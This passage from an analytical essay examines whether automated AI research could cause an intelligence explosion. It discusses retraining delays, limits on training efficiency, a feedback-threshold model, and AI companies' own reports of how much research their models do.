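Shortening the runs makes the company's models somewhat less capable for most of the year, then far more capable. The run lengths (3 months, 2.25 months, 1.69 months and so on) add up to no more than 12 months, so in theory the company could finish any number of generations within the year. In practice it could not, because by the eighth generation a run would last only 12 days, and the researchers would have to find another twofold gain in that time.

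Davidson analyses the same trade-off in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. By his central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six because the company must use one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Acceleration therefore takes only about 20 per cent longer.

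This estimate assumes that runs get shorter gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also simulated a company that automates its research suddenly, while its runs are still long. The table shows how long his equations take to reach infinite efficiency. Real progress would hit a limit first, so only the comparison between the columns is useful.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
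|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining therefore delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, if r is high enough. The delay matters most for predictions of an explosion within weeks. Davidson's calculations suggest that if the first training run takes 100 days, an explosion is unlikely even within ten months, unless the feedback is extremely strong or the company gets large gains without retraining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the delay between an improvement and its use in research as a separate quantity, alongside the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further gains. A company could have strong feedback and still improve slowly because each improvement takes months to be used in its research.

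Some gains don't require waiting for a full training run, including better harnesses, faster routines and rounding the weights so that more copies fit on the same chips. AIDE² proposed 99 harness rewrites in eight days, so a similar system could propose more than a thousand during one three-month run, although AIDE²'s later rewrites added little. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and some architecture changes, such as Puzzle's, take longer but start from the existing weights. A fast series of gains would probably combine many of these changes with occasional full runs. The main uncertainty is how much they could add before another full run became necessary.

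### How far efficiency could rise

Efficiency also has a physical limit, since no software could make a pocket calculator match a leading scientist. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away this limit is, starting from human learning. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations as a person grows up and learns a profession. If training the first AI system able to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They allow for a factor of anywhere from 100 to a million.

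They then argue that human learning is far from the limit. People spend only part of their time studying what they need for their work, and much of the material could be better. The brain also has about 10¹⁴ connections, but by their rough count it processes only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. If the rule of 20 tokens per weight applied to the brain, it would need about two million times as much data. Adding up such possibilities, they estimate that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first system that can automate research.

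This is the weakest of their estimates. They acknowledge that a rule fitted to transformers may not apply to brains, and the estimate for human learning could also be off by a large factor. They also note that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an acceleration driven by software alone would last beyond one order of magnitude. Even if the limit is distant, returns could fall sharply long before software reaches it.

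The supply of good training data could cap these gains at a lower level. Forethought points out that better software includes methods that reach the same ability with less data, so faster progress doesn't require ever more text. But it concedes that data quality would have to keep rising. Developers now get their best data from human writing, paid experts and software that people have built. An AI system that had surpassed those sources would have to produce better data itself.

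An AI system that trained itself to do AI research would need an outside test of its output, as in other self-training. Training loss provides such a test for some parts of AI research, but there is no comparable test for choosing which line of research to pursue. Progress might therefore be much faster on the parts that are easy to check than on the rest.

### Measuring the whole feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine these influences in one chain. Better algorithms raise a model's capabilities, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They call the result a *self-sustaining acceleration* if it would continue without more people or chips. It requires that

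r × g × s > 1

where r is the returns parameter, g is the proportional increase in research effort from one additional point of capability, and s is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms). They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

They estimate from past models that s is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input had both been growing about threefold a year. The condition is met if g is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its total research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

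To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and coding is only part of research, so the true average may be lower.

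An average can conceal a recent increase, though. Suppose the models made no difference to productivity over the first eight points, and all of the gain came over the last eight:

| Total gain in productivity | Gain per point over 16 points | Gain per point over the last 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 4% |
| 2 times | 4% | 9% |
| 4 times | 9% | 19% |

If the fourfold figure were right and the gains had come late, the feedback would already exceed the threshold. The first two rows use the range that technical workers gave in a METR survey, and both are below the threshold.

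The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency has been growing 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. One cited estimate puts the yearly gain from all sources at tenfold. If research input were still growing threefold, that would lower the threshold to 7 per cent, and even the 9 per cent average would be enough. But research input has probably grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

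Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. This is a reasonable reading of their numbers, but they can't be used to determine with much confidence whether the feedback is already self-sustaining.

An acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose a developer's costs are split equally between two processes, both necessary, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Progress speeds up while the cost of that process is falling, then stalls because the other process costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

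METR's experiments with the NanoGPT contest are consistent with this. Contestants estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent reduction in training time. An agent's first improvements were cheaper, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. That result came from a single run on a heavily optimised program, so it shows that returns can collapse in a mature project but is weaker evidence of how quickly they fall elsewhere.

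Other parts of the model could strengthen the feedback. A company that earns more from better AI models can buy more chips, which removes the restriction that Eth and Davidson imposed on their scenario. This loop is slower because building data centres takes time and can meet local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

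Two of the researchers, writing for METR, said they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much of their research is done by AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it.

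If the rating is right, the increase is very large, but leading a quarter of the work needn't make research much faster. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, while people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed and could not start anything new, the whole project would finish only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this point more generally. In its model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, even a small human share can hold back everything else.

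This makes the 26 per cent figure compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The comparison isn't exact, because people at Anthropic also use Claude for work they lead themselves. But the pace of progress is closer to the subject of premise 6 than the share of work a model leads.

Other measurements have similar limits. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. It also compared Claude's choices about the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This comparison is more relevant to the direction of research, where human judgement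 seemed hardest to replace, but Anthropic again ran the test itself.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The system is evidently useful, but far from the fully automated researchers in Eth and Davidson's scenario. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

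All these figures come from companies that sell the models, and outsiders can't reproduce most of them. The companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate how useful their models are. They may also have reasons to play down a dangerous acceleration, so the figures could be too high or too low.

People who follow the same developments disagree about how significant they are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for companies and governments to coordinate on the pace of progress. In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* why such an explosion was so hard to see in the data. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Nathan Lambert expects AI to speed up research, but without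 runaway growth.

Part of this dispute is over the definition of recursive self-improvement. On the loosest definition, Amodei's statement is true and doesn't contradict Lambert's prediction. The disagreement with Naam is more substantial, because he doubts that having models do more of the work has produced faster results.

Better data could narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and computation, then comparing their progress. This would directly measure how far additional AI labour can make up for a shortage of computation.
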